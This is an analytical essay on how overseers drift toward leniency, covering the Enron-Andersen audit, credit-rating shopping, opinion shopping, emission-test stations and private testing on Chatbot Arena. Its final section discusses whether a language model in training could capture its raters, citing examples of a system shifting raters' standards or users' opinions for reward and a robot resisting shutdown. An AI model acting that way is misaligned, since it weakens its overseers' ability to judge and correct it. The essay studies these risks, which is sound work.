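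Consulting might both help and harm the same audit. It teaches the auditor about the company and gives the auditor more to lose from a scandal, but it also lets managers threaten to take away the consulting fees. Brown and colleagues note that most studies look for a straight-line relationship, which can miss such opposing effects. Suppose accounts score 5 for quality when the auditor does no consulting, 8 when it does a moderate amount and 5 when it does a great deal. The straight line that best fits these three scores is flat, so such a study would find no relationship. Studies of share prices can also miss an effect, because investors who had already guessed the fees would not react to their disclosure. Using methods meant to avoid these problems, Brown and colleagues found somewhat stronger evidence that dependence on consulting fees lowers the quality of accounts, though the effect may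 be small. They still concluded that, once fees were disclosed, a ban on such consulting would probably improve little.

The most serious limitation is that the studies compare auditors who earn more from a client with auditors who earn less, and the audited company pays all of them. If being the company's auditor is enough to bias judgement, as the experiments with fixed fees suggest, every auditor in the data could be too lenient by about the same amount, and the size of the fee would not predict how lenient an auditor was. The fee studies are good evidence against the idea that consulting routinely corrupted otherwise impartial audits. But measuring a bias that all these auditors might share would require comparing them with auditors whom the company neither chose nor paid.

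## Enron and Arthur Andersen

Studies of audit fees can only infer an auditor's leniency from the client's published accounts. Enron, a Houston energy company audited by Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Investigators afterward obtained more direct evidence, including e-mails and notes that Andersen's auditors wrote during the audits.

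Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) wrote *Report of Investigation* for Enron's board after examining the company's most suspicious deals. All three were Enron directors, though Powers and Troubh joined the board only after the scandal broke, and Winokur took no part in judging the board's conduct. They could not compel anyone to testify, saw only some of Andersen's working papers, and took accounting advice from Deloitte & Touche, an Andersen competitor. Their figures come largely from Enron's own corrections, but their criticism of Andersen needs checking against other sources.

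### What the partnerships did to Enron's accounts

A company normally has to show its debts on its balance sheet. Under the American rules of the time, it could leave out the debts of a "special purpose entity", a separate business set up for a particular deal, if an independent owner controlled the entity and had an investment at risk equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets. If an entity had $100 million in assets, an outsider's $3 million could keep the other $97 million of its financing off the company's balance sheet.

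Some of Enron's entities did not have even the 3%. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out its partner in an investment fund called JEDI without showing JEDI's debts. It helped an employee, Michael Kopper, set up an entity called Chewco to buy the partner's share. Chewco had no outside investor and borrowed almost all the money, but Enron still left both Chewco and JEDI off its balance sheet. In 1999 Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, to do business with Enron. The board let Fastow run them while he stayed on as chief financial officer. An entity that relied on LJM1 for its outside money also failed the 3% test.

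In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts for Chewco and LJM1. The corrections, in millions of dollars, were large:

| Year | Net income first reported | Amount by which it was too high | Debt left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 628 |

These corrections do not cover the Raptors, four entities that Enron used to hide losses on its investments. In a simplified example with invented numbers, Enron owns start-up shares worth 100 and gives an entity Enron shares worth 100. In return, the entity promises to cover any fall in the value of the start-up shares. If they fall to 60, Enron records a loss of 40 and a payment of 40 due from the entity, so its reported profit does not change. Unlike a real insurer, the entity can pay only with the shares Enron gave it, so Enron's shareholders still bear the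 loss. If the start-up shares fall to 40 and Enron's share price halves, the entity owes 60 but has only 50.

In the second half of 2000, the Raptors supplied $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported. Then Enron's share price and the value of its investments both fell, and two of the Raptors could no longer cover what they owed. In March 2001, just before the quarter ended, Enron avoided a charge of more than $500 million by transferring contracts for more than $800 million of its own stock to the Raptors. It closed the Raptors in September. On October 16 it announced a charge of $544 million and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, mostly to correct accounting errors. Powers and colleagues estimated that the Raptors and similar deals had inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year.

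### What Andersen approved

Andersen advised Enron on how to structure and account for nearly all these deals, then audited the results. According to Enron's records, Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships, on top of its normal audit fees.

Andersen's share of the blame differs from one deal to another. Powers and colleagues could not establish why Chewco broke the 3% rule, or whether the fault lay with Enron's staff, Andersen or Kopper's private interests. Andersen later suspected that Enron had committed fraud over Chewco. If Enron concealed the terms, Andersen was deceived rather than captured. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that the firm had simply been wrong about the entity that relied on LJM1, and this may have been an honest error.

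The Raptors are harder to excuse because Andersen helped design them and so knew where their money came from. By early 2001, some of the four Raptors had large losses and others had profits. Andersen's Enron team let the company combine their results, which hid the losses, although Andersen's accounting experts considered this a "black and white" violation of the rules.

Accounts differ on when the team learned this. Judge Higginbotham wrote in the appeals court's opinion, *United States of America versus Arthur Andersen, LLP* (2004), that the Chicago office told David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, that it would not permit the method, and that the advice had no effect. The government's lawyers, Clement, Wray and Collery, wrote in *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States* that senior people at Andersen discovered in September 2001 that the team had approved the method. The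 team knowingly let Enron break the rules if Duncan had the warning before the accounts came out, but it may have convinced itself that the method was acceptable if the warning came later.

### Enron's influence on its auditor

Enron reported paying Andersen $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. (Higginbotham gives Andersen's revenue from Enron that year as $58 million.) Enron provided only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. The account mattered far more to Duncan, who had led it since 1997, and to his team of more than 100 people, many of whom worked only on Enron in Enron's own offices. The theory of fee dependence predicts trouble even in a large firm when a partner has only one client, as Duncan did. No published evidence shows that Enron threatened to withdraw its fees, and it would hardly have needed to. The evidence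 on fees fits drift better than intent.

Andersen also did internal audit work for Enron. Internal auditors check a company's records and controls on behalf of its managers, and the external auditor then decides how far to rely on their work. When one firm does both jobs, it has to judge its own work. Enron may have had an innocent reason for the arrangement, since a firm that already knows the business can do the work more cheaply. Nobody has produced a document showing that Enron chose it to make the audit more lenient, so this also looks like drift.

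Dozens of Andersen accountants moved to Enron, including Enron's chief accounting officer and treasurer. Andersen's auditors therefore often reviewed decisions by former colleagues, and could see that pleasing Enron might lead to a job there. Companies commonly hired from their auditors, so the hiring alone is weak evidence that Enron planned to influence Andersen. Enron's hires from Andersen also included Sherron Watkins, who became one of the company's best-known critics. In August 2001 she warned Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals".

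The removal of Carl Bass is much stronger evidence of intent. Bass belonged to Andersen's Professional Standards Group, the experts its auditors consulted on difficult questions. He objected repeatedly to Enron's accounting, including its plan in 2000 to record a $50 million gain on a deal with the video rental chain Blockbuster. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes the line "Client sees need to replace Carl" from an Andersen executive's handwritten notes. Andersen took Bass off Enron matters in March 2001. Clement and colleagues describe what appears to be the same removal, without naming the accountant, and quote Andersen's explanation that he was "not sufficiently on board with Enron's accounting attitude".

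Enron could ask for a particular expert's removal only because it knew who was objecting. In an e-mail that month, Bass complained that the client seemed to know everything that went on inside Andersen, and said auditors should not be telling Enron which expert had blocked a request. Andersen's auditors habitually talked openly with the client, which gave Enron the information it needed to act deliberately. Enron's intent and Andersen's drift into this habit therefore both contributed to the removal. The removal did harm even if Enron sincerely considered Bass pedantic, because it changed who would judge the next transaction and showed his colleagues that objecting could get them removed.

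### The decision to keep the client

On February 5, 2001, more than a dozen Andersen partners met, some by telephone, to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. Michael Jones, a partner in Houston, summarized the discussion in an e-mail to Duncan the next day. The partners talked about Fastow's conflict of interest, whether Enron was disclosing enough about the LJM partnerships, and how much the company depended on completing deals to meet its profit targets. They also considered whether the fees might make Andersen look less independent. They thought the fees could reach $100 million a year, but this did not trouble them as long as the type of work was acceptable. They decided to keep Enron because they believed Andersen had the right people and procedures to manage the risk, though the firm removed one of those people about a month later.

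Nothing in the e-mail suggests that the partners planned to approve false accounts. They discussed real risks, which they would have been foolish to write down if they had agreed to cheat. But they treated the fees as a problem only of how outsiders saw Andersen's judgement, not of the judgement itself. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues describe this blind spot in their account of moral seduction.

A week after the e-mail, according to Powers and colleagues, Duncan told the audit committee of Enron's board that Andersen had reviewed the related-party disclosures and would give the accounts a clean opinion. He did not pass on the partners' reservations, so the committee could not consider them. This is harder to attribute to drift, though Duncan may have thought that the earlier meeting had settled the reservations.

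### A bad firm or a bad arrangement

Andersen had other failures on its record. In June 2001, it paid $7 million to settle an SEC case over its audits of Waste Management, which had corrected its earnings by more than $1.7 billion. A month later, the SEC accused the Andersen partner in charge of auditing Sunbeam, a household appliance maker, of fraud. Andersen's executives told Congress that Duncan was to blame for the shredding of Enron documents that began that October, according to CNN/Money's *Andersen blames fired partner* (2002). Vermeer (2005) noted in *Andersen's Tolerance Toward Aggressive Financial Reporting* that commentators disagreed about whether Andersen was an anomaly or a symptom of a problem throughout the profession.

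*Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) compared how often Andersen's clients and those of the other big accounting firms had to restate their financial statements. The study covered about 1,000 large public companies from 1997 to 2001. After adjusting for the clients' size, region and industry and for the year, it found no significant difference between Andersen and its rivals.

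If clients of Andersen's rivals restated their accounts about as often as Andersen's clients did, that is good evidence that Andersen was not uniquely careless. It also means that closing Andersen left investors relying on other large auditors with similar records. The similar rates make it more plausible that the problem lay in the arrangement these firms shared, in which companies chose and paid their auditors and also bought consulting from them.

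However, Duncan's team could have been far worse than other teams and hardly changed Andersen's average, because the comparison counts Enron as one company among all of the firm's large clients. Counting restatements also gives a small correction the same weight as Enron's. Like the fee studies, the comparison cannot show that the arrangement itself caused the damage, because every firm in it worked under the same arrangement.

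A team at Brigham Young University compared recent audits by 199 former Andersen employees, who had become partners at the four largest accounting firms, with audits by 1,446 of their peers. BYU Marriott's *BYU Study* reports that the former Andersen auditors appeared to do better work, and that only 0.8% of their clients later had to restate their accounts. This is evidence against the idea that Andersen was full of poor auditors. It does not show how good its auditors were in 2001, because only some of them became partners elsewhere, and seeing the firm collapse may have made those people more careful. The clients they audit still pay their firms, so good auditing is possible under that arrangement.

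### The shredding and the trial

In October 2001, as Enron prepared to announce its losses, Andersen's in-house lawyer Nancy Temple noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". Over the next two weeks, Temple and several partners repeatedly reminded staff to follow the firm's policy on keeping documents. The policy told auditors to discard all papers except those that supported their work, but forbade destroying anything relevant once someone had threatened litigation. Michael Odom, a partner in Houston, told staff that it would be "great" if documents were destroyed under the policy the day before a lawsuit.

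After learning that the SEC had asked Enron for documents, Duncan told the whole Enron team on October 23 to comply with the policy. The paper carted away from the Houston office usually weighed less than 500 pounds at a time, but on October 25 it weighed nearly 2,500 pounds. Staff also deleted tens of thousands of e-mails and other files. They stopped on November 9, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

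Andersen said that the Houston team was tidying its files before supervisors visited from Chicago, and pointed out that it had kept many papers, including 1,660 boxes from people's desks. But according to evidence at the trial, on October 31 Duncan began to destroy a document marked "smoking gun" in front of an Andersen investigator and said, "we don't need this."

The government charged Andersen with corruptly persuading its staff to destroy evidence. The jury deliberated for seven days, reported that it was deadlocked, and convicted the firm three days later, on June 15, 2002. The court sentenced Andersen to a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. The damage to its business was far greater. Accounting Today's *Two Years Later, Circuit Court Judges Uphold Andersen Conviction* (2004) reports that the firm stopped auditing in August 2002.

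In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, Chief Justice Rehnquist (2005) explained that the trial judge had told the jury it could convict even if Andersen sincerely believed its conduct was lawful. At the government's request, the judge had also dropped "dishonestly" from the usual definition of "corruptly" and added "impede", which can describe innocent behaviour. The law required that Andersen's people knew they were doing wrong, but the jury never had to decide whether they knew. That December, the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Arthur Andersen, LLP* (2005) returned the case to the trial court so that the government could drop the charge. Duncan, who had pleaded guilty in 2002, withdrew his plea the same month.

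The reversal did not establish that Andersen was innocent, and neither court ruled on whether its audits had been independent. The shredding shows at most what some people at Andersen intended in October 2001, when they already feared an investigation. They might have approved the Raptors in good faith and only later tried to hide the result.

### The other overseers

Enron's board knew that Fastow's partnerships created a conflict of interest, but approved them because it trusted other people's controls to contain the conflict. Its committees reviewed the deals briefly once a year. Nobody asked Fastow how much the partnerships had paid him, which was more than $30 million, until October 2001. When a board committee considered the first Raptor, it heard that the deal might attract "accounting scrutiny" and that Andersen was "comfortable" with it. Powers and colleagues thought the board had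 reasonably relied on Andersen's judgement about the accounts, but blamed the board for failing to understand deals it had approved.

The major credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, kept Enron at investment grade until four days before the bankruptcy. Staff of the Senate's Governmental Affairs Committee reported in 2002 that the SEC had not fully reviewed any of Enron's annual reports after the one for 1997. The SEC opened its inquiry in August 2001, after a Wall Street Journal article had suggested improprieties. The congressional hearings that followed covered lax regulation by the SEC, among other subjects, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*. All of this could have happened without capture, because an agency with too few staff may give low priority to a company with a clean audit opinion. Andersen's approval could therefore have weakened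 the other checks as well.

Some people inside Enron raised concerns. Jeffrey McMahon, then its treasurer, told Powers and colleagues that he had warned Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, in March 2000 that Fastow was putting pressure on employees who negotiated with the partnerships. Skilling disputed parts of this account. When Watkins went to Lay in 2001, Lay asked Vinson & Elkins, Enron's main outside law firm, to look into the deals, even though the firm had advised Enron on many of them.

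## Choosing the lenient evaluator: opinions, ratings and scores

Enron influenced who judged its accounts when it pressed Andersen to replace Carl Bass. Evaluator shopping means choosing among evaluators, or among their results, after learning which is the most favourable. A company that does this may get a flattering result even if every evaluator is honest.

### How honest ratings produce an inflated one

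Suppose a bond deserves a score of 70, and three rating agencies estimate it with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 4 points. Each agency is right on average. If the seller publishes only the highest score, the published score averages about 73.4.

The higher of two ratings equals their average plus half the gap between them. If both ratings are unbiased, so is their average, and the higher rating overstates quality on average by half the expected gap. If the errors are also independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so the average overstatement is about 0.56σ. It rises to about 0.85σ for the highest of three ratings and about 1.54σ for the highest of ten.

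Errors that all the agencies share don't add to the overstatement, because they affect every agency's rating equally. If any two agencies' errors have a correlation of c, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − c) compared with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, built a model of the ratings market on this effect. They wanted to explain why inflated credit ratings became a serious concern only shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, although sellers of bonds had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s. In the model, a seller can buy a private "shadow rating" from one or both of two agencies. Each rating equals the asset's true payoff plus random error. The seller decides which ratings to publish and then auctions the asset to investors, who pay

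p = (E − ρVx) / r.

Here E is the payoff investors expect, V is their remaining uncertainty about it, ρ is their dislike of risk, x is the number of shares on sale and r is the return on a safe investment. Publishing a second rating raises the price by lowering V, while hiding the lower rating raises the price by raising E.

Skreta and Veldkamp call an asset more complex if its ratings contain more error. For simple assets, the agencies nearly agree, so the seller gains little by hiding a rating and publishes both. Above a certain level of complexity, the ratings differ enough that the seller hides the lower one, and published ratings become inflated even though no agency has changed its methods. The seller may then prefer to design a more complex asset to get a wider choice of ratings. But investors largely ignore very unreliable ratings, so sellers have less reason to buy them.

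A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a complex product that pools debts and divides them into slices, or tranches, some of which have first claim on the repayments. CDO sales grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006, and this timing fits the shopping explanation. But shopping cannot explain the ratings inflation that came from mistakes the agencies shared, such as underestimating how many mortgages would default at once.

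In this model, more competition among agencies increases the bias from shopping only if sellers consult more agencies as a result. With σ at 4 points, consulting three agencies instead of two raises the average overstatement from about 2.3 points to 3.4. *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* (2009), a shorter essay by the same economists, adds that competition may also make ratings cheaper, so that sellers buy more of them.

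Investors who knew that a seller had picked the best of three ratings could subtract 0.85σ and lose nothing. The inflation therefore matters only while investors underestimate how much shopping goes on. Forcing sellers to disclose every rating would help in theory, but a seller can slightly redesign the asset after a bad rating, and the old rating then no longer applies. (Having investors pay for ratings would remove this bias, at the risk that too few would pay.)

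### Results, evaluators and incentives

Shopping for evaluations can favor a company in three ways. The company can publish the best of several results, as in Skreta and Veldkamp's model. It can hire or keep the evaluator it expects to be lenient. And evaluators who notice that lenient ones get the work can become more lenient themselves.

Choosing among results misleads the public but doesn't change any evaluator's judgement, so it is closer to gaming a measure than to corrector capture. Choosing among evaluators changes who does the correcting, and evaluators who adapt to win work change how they correct. Both meet the definition of corrector capture, although people disagree about whether unplanned selection should count. The remedies also differ, because publishing every result would solve the first problem but might not affect the other two.

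### Dismissing the auditor

"Opinion shopping" is replacing an auditor to avoid an unfavourable opinion. American researchers once concluded that it did not work, because companies that changed auditors did not generally get better opinions from the new one. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) tests the practice differently, using British data, and *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) explains why comparing the old and new opinions is misleading.

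Suppose 70% of a group of struggling companies received unfavourable opinions last year. Their finances have since worsened, so their old auditors would now give 90% of them unfavourable opinions, while new auditors would give 70%. If they all switch, the rate stays the same as last year, even though switching has spared 20% of the companies an unfavourable opinion.

Lennox therefore estimated what would have happened if each company had made the opposite choice. A statistical model used the company's finances, previous opinion and choice of auditor to predict its probability of receiving an unfavourable opinion, both if it kept its auditor and if it switched. If companies shop successfully, they should dismiss their auditors more often when a new one would be less likely to give an unfavourable opinion.

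Lennox found this pattern in Britain and then in the United States. The American data, from 1996 to 1998, included 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor. Lennox attributed 17% of the dismissals, about 140, to opinion shopping. These came later in the reporting period than other dismissals, when managers could better predict the old auditor's opinion and the new auditor had less time to find problems. Audit committees were also more likely to disapprove of them, and independent members were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved.

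The estimate depends on how well the model predicts opinions that no auditor ever gave. An auditor knows things about a client that its financial ratios don't show, and a new auditor who is less likely to object may also be more accurate. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that moved to a different office of the same accounting firm and then received better going-concern opinions. The researchers thought these companies were mostly looking for expertise. But a search for expertise doesn't readily explain why audit committees disapproved of the dismissals that Lennox identified. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) used Lennox's method in Spain in *Opinion-shopping* and found successful shopping between accounting firms but not between partners.

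### Banks that chose their supervisor

Banks can similarly shop for a supervisor, because their charter, or operating licence, determines who supervises them. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks, known as thrifts, and paid its costs from the fees it charged them, so it lost income whenever a large thrift left.

Countrywide, one of the largest US mortgage lenders, moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in March 2007. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve had supervised it until then. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report quotes an internal Countrywide document that described OTS supervision of parent companies as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve's. In 2008 The Washington Post reported, from interviews with Countrywide executives, that the OTS had presented itself as the less antagonistic regulator.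 If so, the OTS was adapting to attract a company that could choose its evaluator.

The agency was also lenient with thrifts it already supervised. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that Washington Mutual paid 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008, but the agency did not force the bank to improve its lending. Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. The Treasury's inspector general found that an OTS official had let another thrift, IndyMac, count $18 million it received in May 2008 as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac officially "well capitalized" for the quarter, but it failed that July.

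The examiners at Washington Mutual found the problems, so the leniency came from higher in the agency. Fees are a plausible reason, but these cases have no comparison group. Thrifts specialized in mortgages and would have suffered badly in 2008 under any supervisor. Countrywide had also made bad loans before it switched supervisors, so the switch could not have caused those. Countrywide's case is good evidence that a bank shopped for a supervisor and that the new supervisor wanted its business, but weaker evidence that the switch increased the losses.

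### Emission tests on every other corner

Vehicle inspections provide a much larger sample. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Since garages cannot charge less than their rivals, one way to compete is to let cars pass. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repair work is worth far more than the test.

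*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. It compared the pass rates of stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for neighbourhood, year, mileage and the car's make, model and age. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on the adjustments. About 7% of cars fail, so this is roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

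Stations close to rivals might simply test cleaner cars, but several comparisons suggest they were cheating:

- The 442 stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby.
- Mechanics can erase a car's stored fault codes, which also resets some of its self-checks. The rules allow two unfinished self-checks on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older, more easily manipulated cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.
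- New stations, which have few regular customers, responded more strongly, with a rise of about 0.29 points per rival.
- Rivals had no significant effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to go elsewhere.

The difference between older and newer cars is the most convincing result, because the effect appears where cheating was easier. But the effect is small on average, and the researchers inferred the cheating rather than observing it. The main comparison is also between different stations, so it cannot fully distinguish stations that became lenient from lenient stations that survived. About a fifth of the stations closed during the study. If strict stations closed more often, competition could have made testing more lenient overall without changing any mechanic's behaviour.

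Stricter limits may not help much if inspectors can get around them. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emission standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

### Did rating agencies stay honest?

Skreta and Veldkamp assumed that agencies report what they believe, which competing emissions inspectors do not always do. They argued that ratings inflation could persist even if the agencies no longer had conflicts of interest, though they did not deny that real agencies might skew their ratings.

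Some evidence supports the view that sellers merely select among ratings. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that tranches rated only by Standard & Poor's (S&P) were more likely to be downgraded later than those rated only by Moody's or Fitch. A seller who could get only one good rating might well have published only that one. However, two or three agencies had rated more than 80% of the tranches, which left sellers less room to shop for ratings.

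Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, compared the selection account with "catering", in which agencies relax their standards to win business. They started with 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. CDOs with top ratings from both main agencies, Moody's and S&P, did worse than those with a top rating from only one. After adjusting for the type of CDO, the year and the interest rate spread, the odds of a formal default event were about 0.37 times as high for CDOs with one rating as for those with two. If agencies were honest and sellers shopped, the CDOs with two top ratings should have done better, because they had satisfied two independent agencies. Investors seem to have expected this, since they demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on CDOs with only one.

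The researchers then examined the agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. Moody's and S&P differed by 30% on average in how likely they thought the underlying debts were to default, and by 57% in how strongly they thought defaults were correlated. These differences should have changed the size of the top-rated tranche by about 10%, yet the two agencies usually approved the same size. They closed the gap with adjustments beyond what their models supported. When Moody's model allowed 10% more top-rated debt than S&P's, S&P adjusted its figure upward by about 7%. Moody's also adjusted upward when S&P's assumptions were more lenient, but by about half as much.

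Larger upward adjustments predicted more severe downgrades later, which counts against the possibility that an agency adjusted for a good reason, such as information its model left out. The agency that had originally thought the debts riskier also tended to downgrade them further, as if it were returning to its first opinion.

Catering explains these results better than selection among honest ratings. Only 11% of the CDOs had a rating from just one of the two agencies, though, and those may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Catering depends on the threat of shopping. A former Moody's manager told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission about rejecting one questionable deal, after which the banker went to another agency and got the two top ratings he wanted. Agencies that expect this have a reason to give in before the client leaves. If they do, there would be fewer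 rejected ratings even though the pressure was stronger.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

AI companies have a similar choice when they test their models. The website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began as a university research project in 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using essentially the same formula as a reward model. On its scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

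In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and keep the results private. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had ten private versions between January and March 2025, while the researchers found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

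The researchers first simulated the advantage by drawing versions of a model from a distribution centred on a score of 1200, generating votes and recording the best result. In the main text, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, which is hard to reconcile with the main text's figure. Both figures depend on the researchers' assumption about how much the versions differ.

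In a live experiment, which did not rely on that assumption, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the error ranges for the identical copies overlapped. They did, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that error. The ranges were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if they are 95% ranges. Publishing only the higher of two identical copies' scores would then add about 6 points on average, and publishing the highest of 27 would add about 22.

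Arena also said that the simulation's spread was arbitrary. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. The best of 50 normal draws is about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so Arena's figure implies a standard deviation of only about 5 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) resampled 4,676 Arena matches and estimated the gain from 27 tests at 32 to 56 points, depending on how the votes were processed. The estimates differ largely because they assume different amounts of error. Scores based on more votes contain less error, but the error falls slowly. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies the same problem on benchmarks with fixed tasks, calculates that halving the winner's expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

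Arena's best argument is that testing helps companies find better models. Suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. On average, the top version's measured score will be about 17 points above the group's mean, with about 14 points from a real difference and 3 from luck. If the versions are identical, the entire gain of about 8 points is luck.

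Even the real part of the improvement is only an improvement in winning votes. The first Llama 4 model Meta entered on the leaderboard was a version tuned to please people. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer and that they would also test the version the public could download.

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that Cohere had tested more unreleased models that year than OpenAI or xAI. Equal access would make the contest fairer but would not make the scores more accurate, because every company could then publish its luckiest result.

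The operators have changed several rules since. In May 2025 LMArena (now Arena) began marking a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The label stayed until the released model received 2,000 new votes. The site also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the public leaderboard. By April 2026, Arena was marking all scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes had come in. New votes are a good remedy for luck because they measure the version again after the company has chosen it.

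Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every private result permanently and suggested a limit of about three versions at a time. Under the May 2025 policy, the site still shared results for unreleased models only with the developer, so outsiders could not tell how many attempts preceded a published score.

Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks, as rating agencies do from the sellers of bonds. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that annualized revenue from this service had reached $100 million. When investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion that October, Arena said in its announcement that the world needed a neutral third party to test AI, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The dispute over private testing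 began before Arena sold these evaluations, so it is not evidence of whether the fees have affected any score.

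## Whether capture requires intent, in firms and in trained AI

A company that replaces its auditor to get a better opinion does so on purpose. A language model in training may have no purposes at all, which suggests a reassuring argument:

1. Capture happens only when an optimizer sets out to influence its corrector.
2. An AI system in training does not set out to do anything.
3. So an AI system in training cannot capture the people who rate it.

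The first premise matches Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of regulatory capture. But they meant that definition to prevent careless accusations, and it doesn't imply that the public can trust an overseer who drifts for some other reason.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, even when the manipulator is a person. Carroll and colleagues cite definitions that require an intention to manipulate, but also Baron's view that it is enough to pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. A chief executive determined to hit a profit target could fit Baron's description without planning to weaken the auditor. If intent were dropped altogether, a system that misled someone once while trying out answers at random would count as manipulative. The definition of corrector capture avoids this problem by requiring a lasting shift.

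The second premise depends on what an intention is.

### Intent and incentive

In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues say that an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting. This definition does not mention consciousness. They test for intent by supposing that another action would also bring about the outcome, and asking whether that action would then be just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to collect the money, because he would not light the fire if he were sure to get it anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, even though he foresaw it, because he would still light the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway.

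The definition also covers the steps toward a goal. A robot that must resist being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends to resist. A model that changed its raters' standards as a step toward higher scores would intend the change. Enron's objection to Carl Bass also fits the definition, because Enron would have had little reason to want him replaced if it had been sure of getting its accounting approved while he stayed.

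An AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test in which they guarantee the outcome and see whether the system acts differently. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit, kept hinting when the user said "apple", and stopped when the user said "banana". GPT-4 could therefore act with intent, in this sense, when a prompt gave it a goal. The result does not show that training on ratings gives a model the goal of earning good ratings.

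The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user. A simpler explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

An incentive, unlike an intention, is a feature of the system's situation. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents that situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A system can have an "instrumental control incentive" to influence something if a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through that thing, to its reward. On a news site, the choice of posts affects a user's opinions, and those opinions affect what the user clicks, so a system rewarded for clicks could gain by changing opinions. The designers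 can remove this path by instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions.

The diagram shows where an incentive could exist, but not how strong it is or whether any system acts on it. A language model's raters are on such a path whenever the model's answers can affect how they judge later answers.

### Auditors assigned at random

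Oversight can also drift through selection alone, without anyone intending it. Suppose every company draws its auditor at random from a pool that is half lenient and half strict, and keeps that auditor. Lenient auditors approve flattering accounts, which make it easier to borrow. Each year, 5% of the companies with lenient auditors fail, compared with 20% of those with strict ones. A new company replaces each failed one and draws its auditor from the same pool.

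The share of companies with lenient auditors rises from 50% to about 65% in five years. It eventually settles at 80%, four times the share with strict auditors, because companies with strict auditors fail four times as often.

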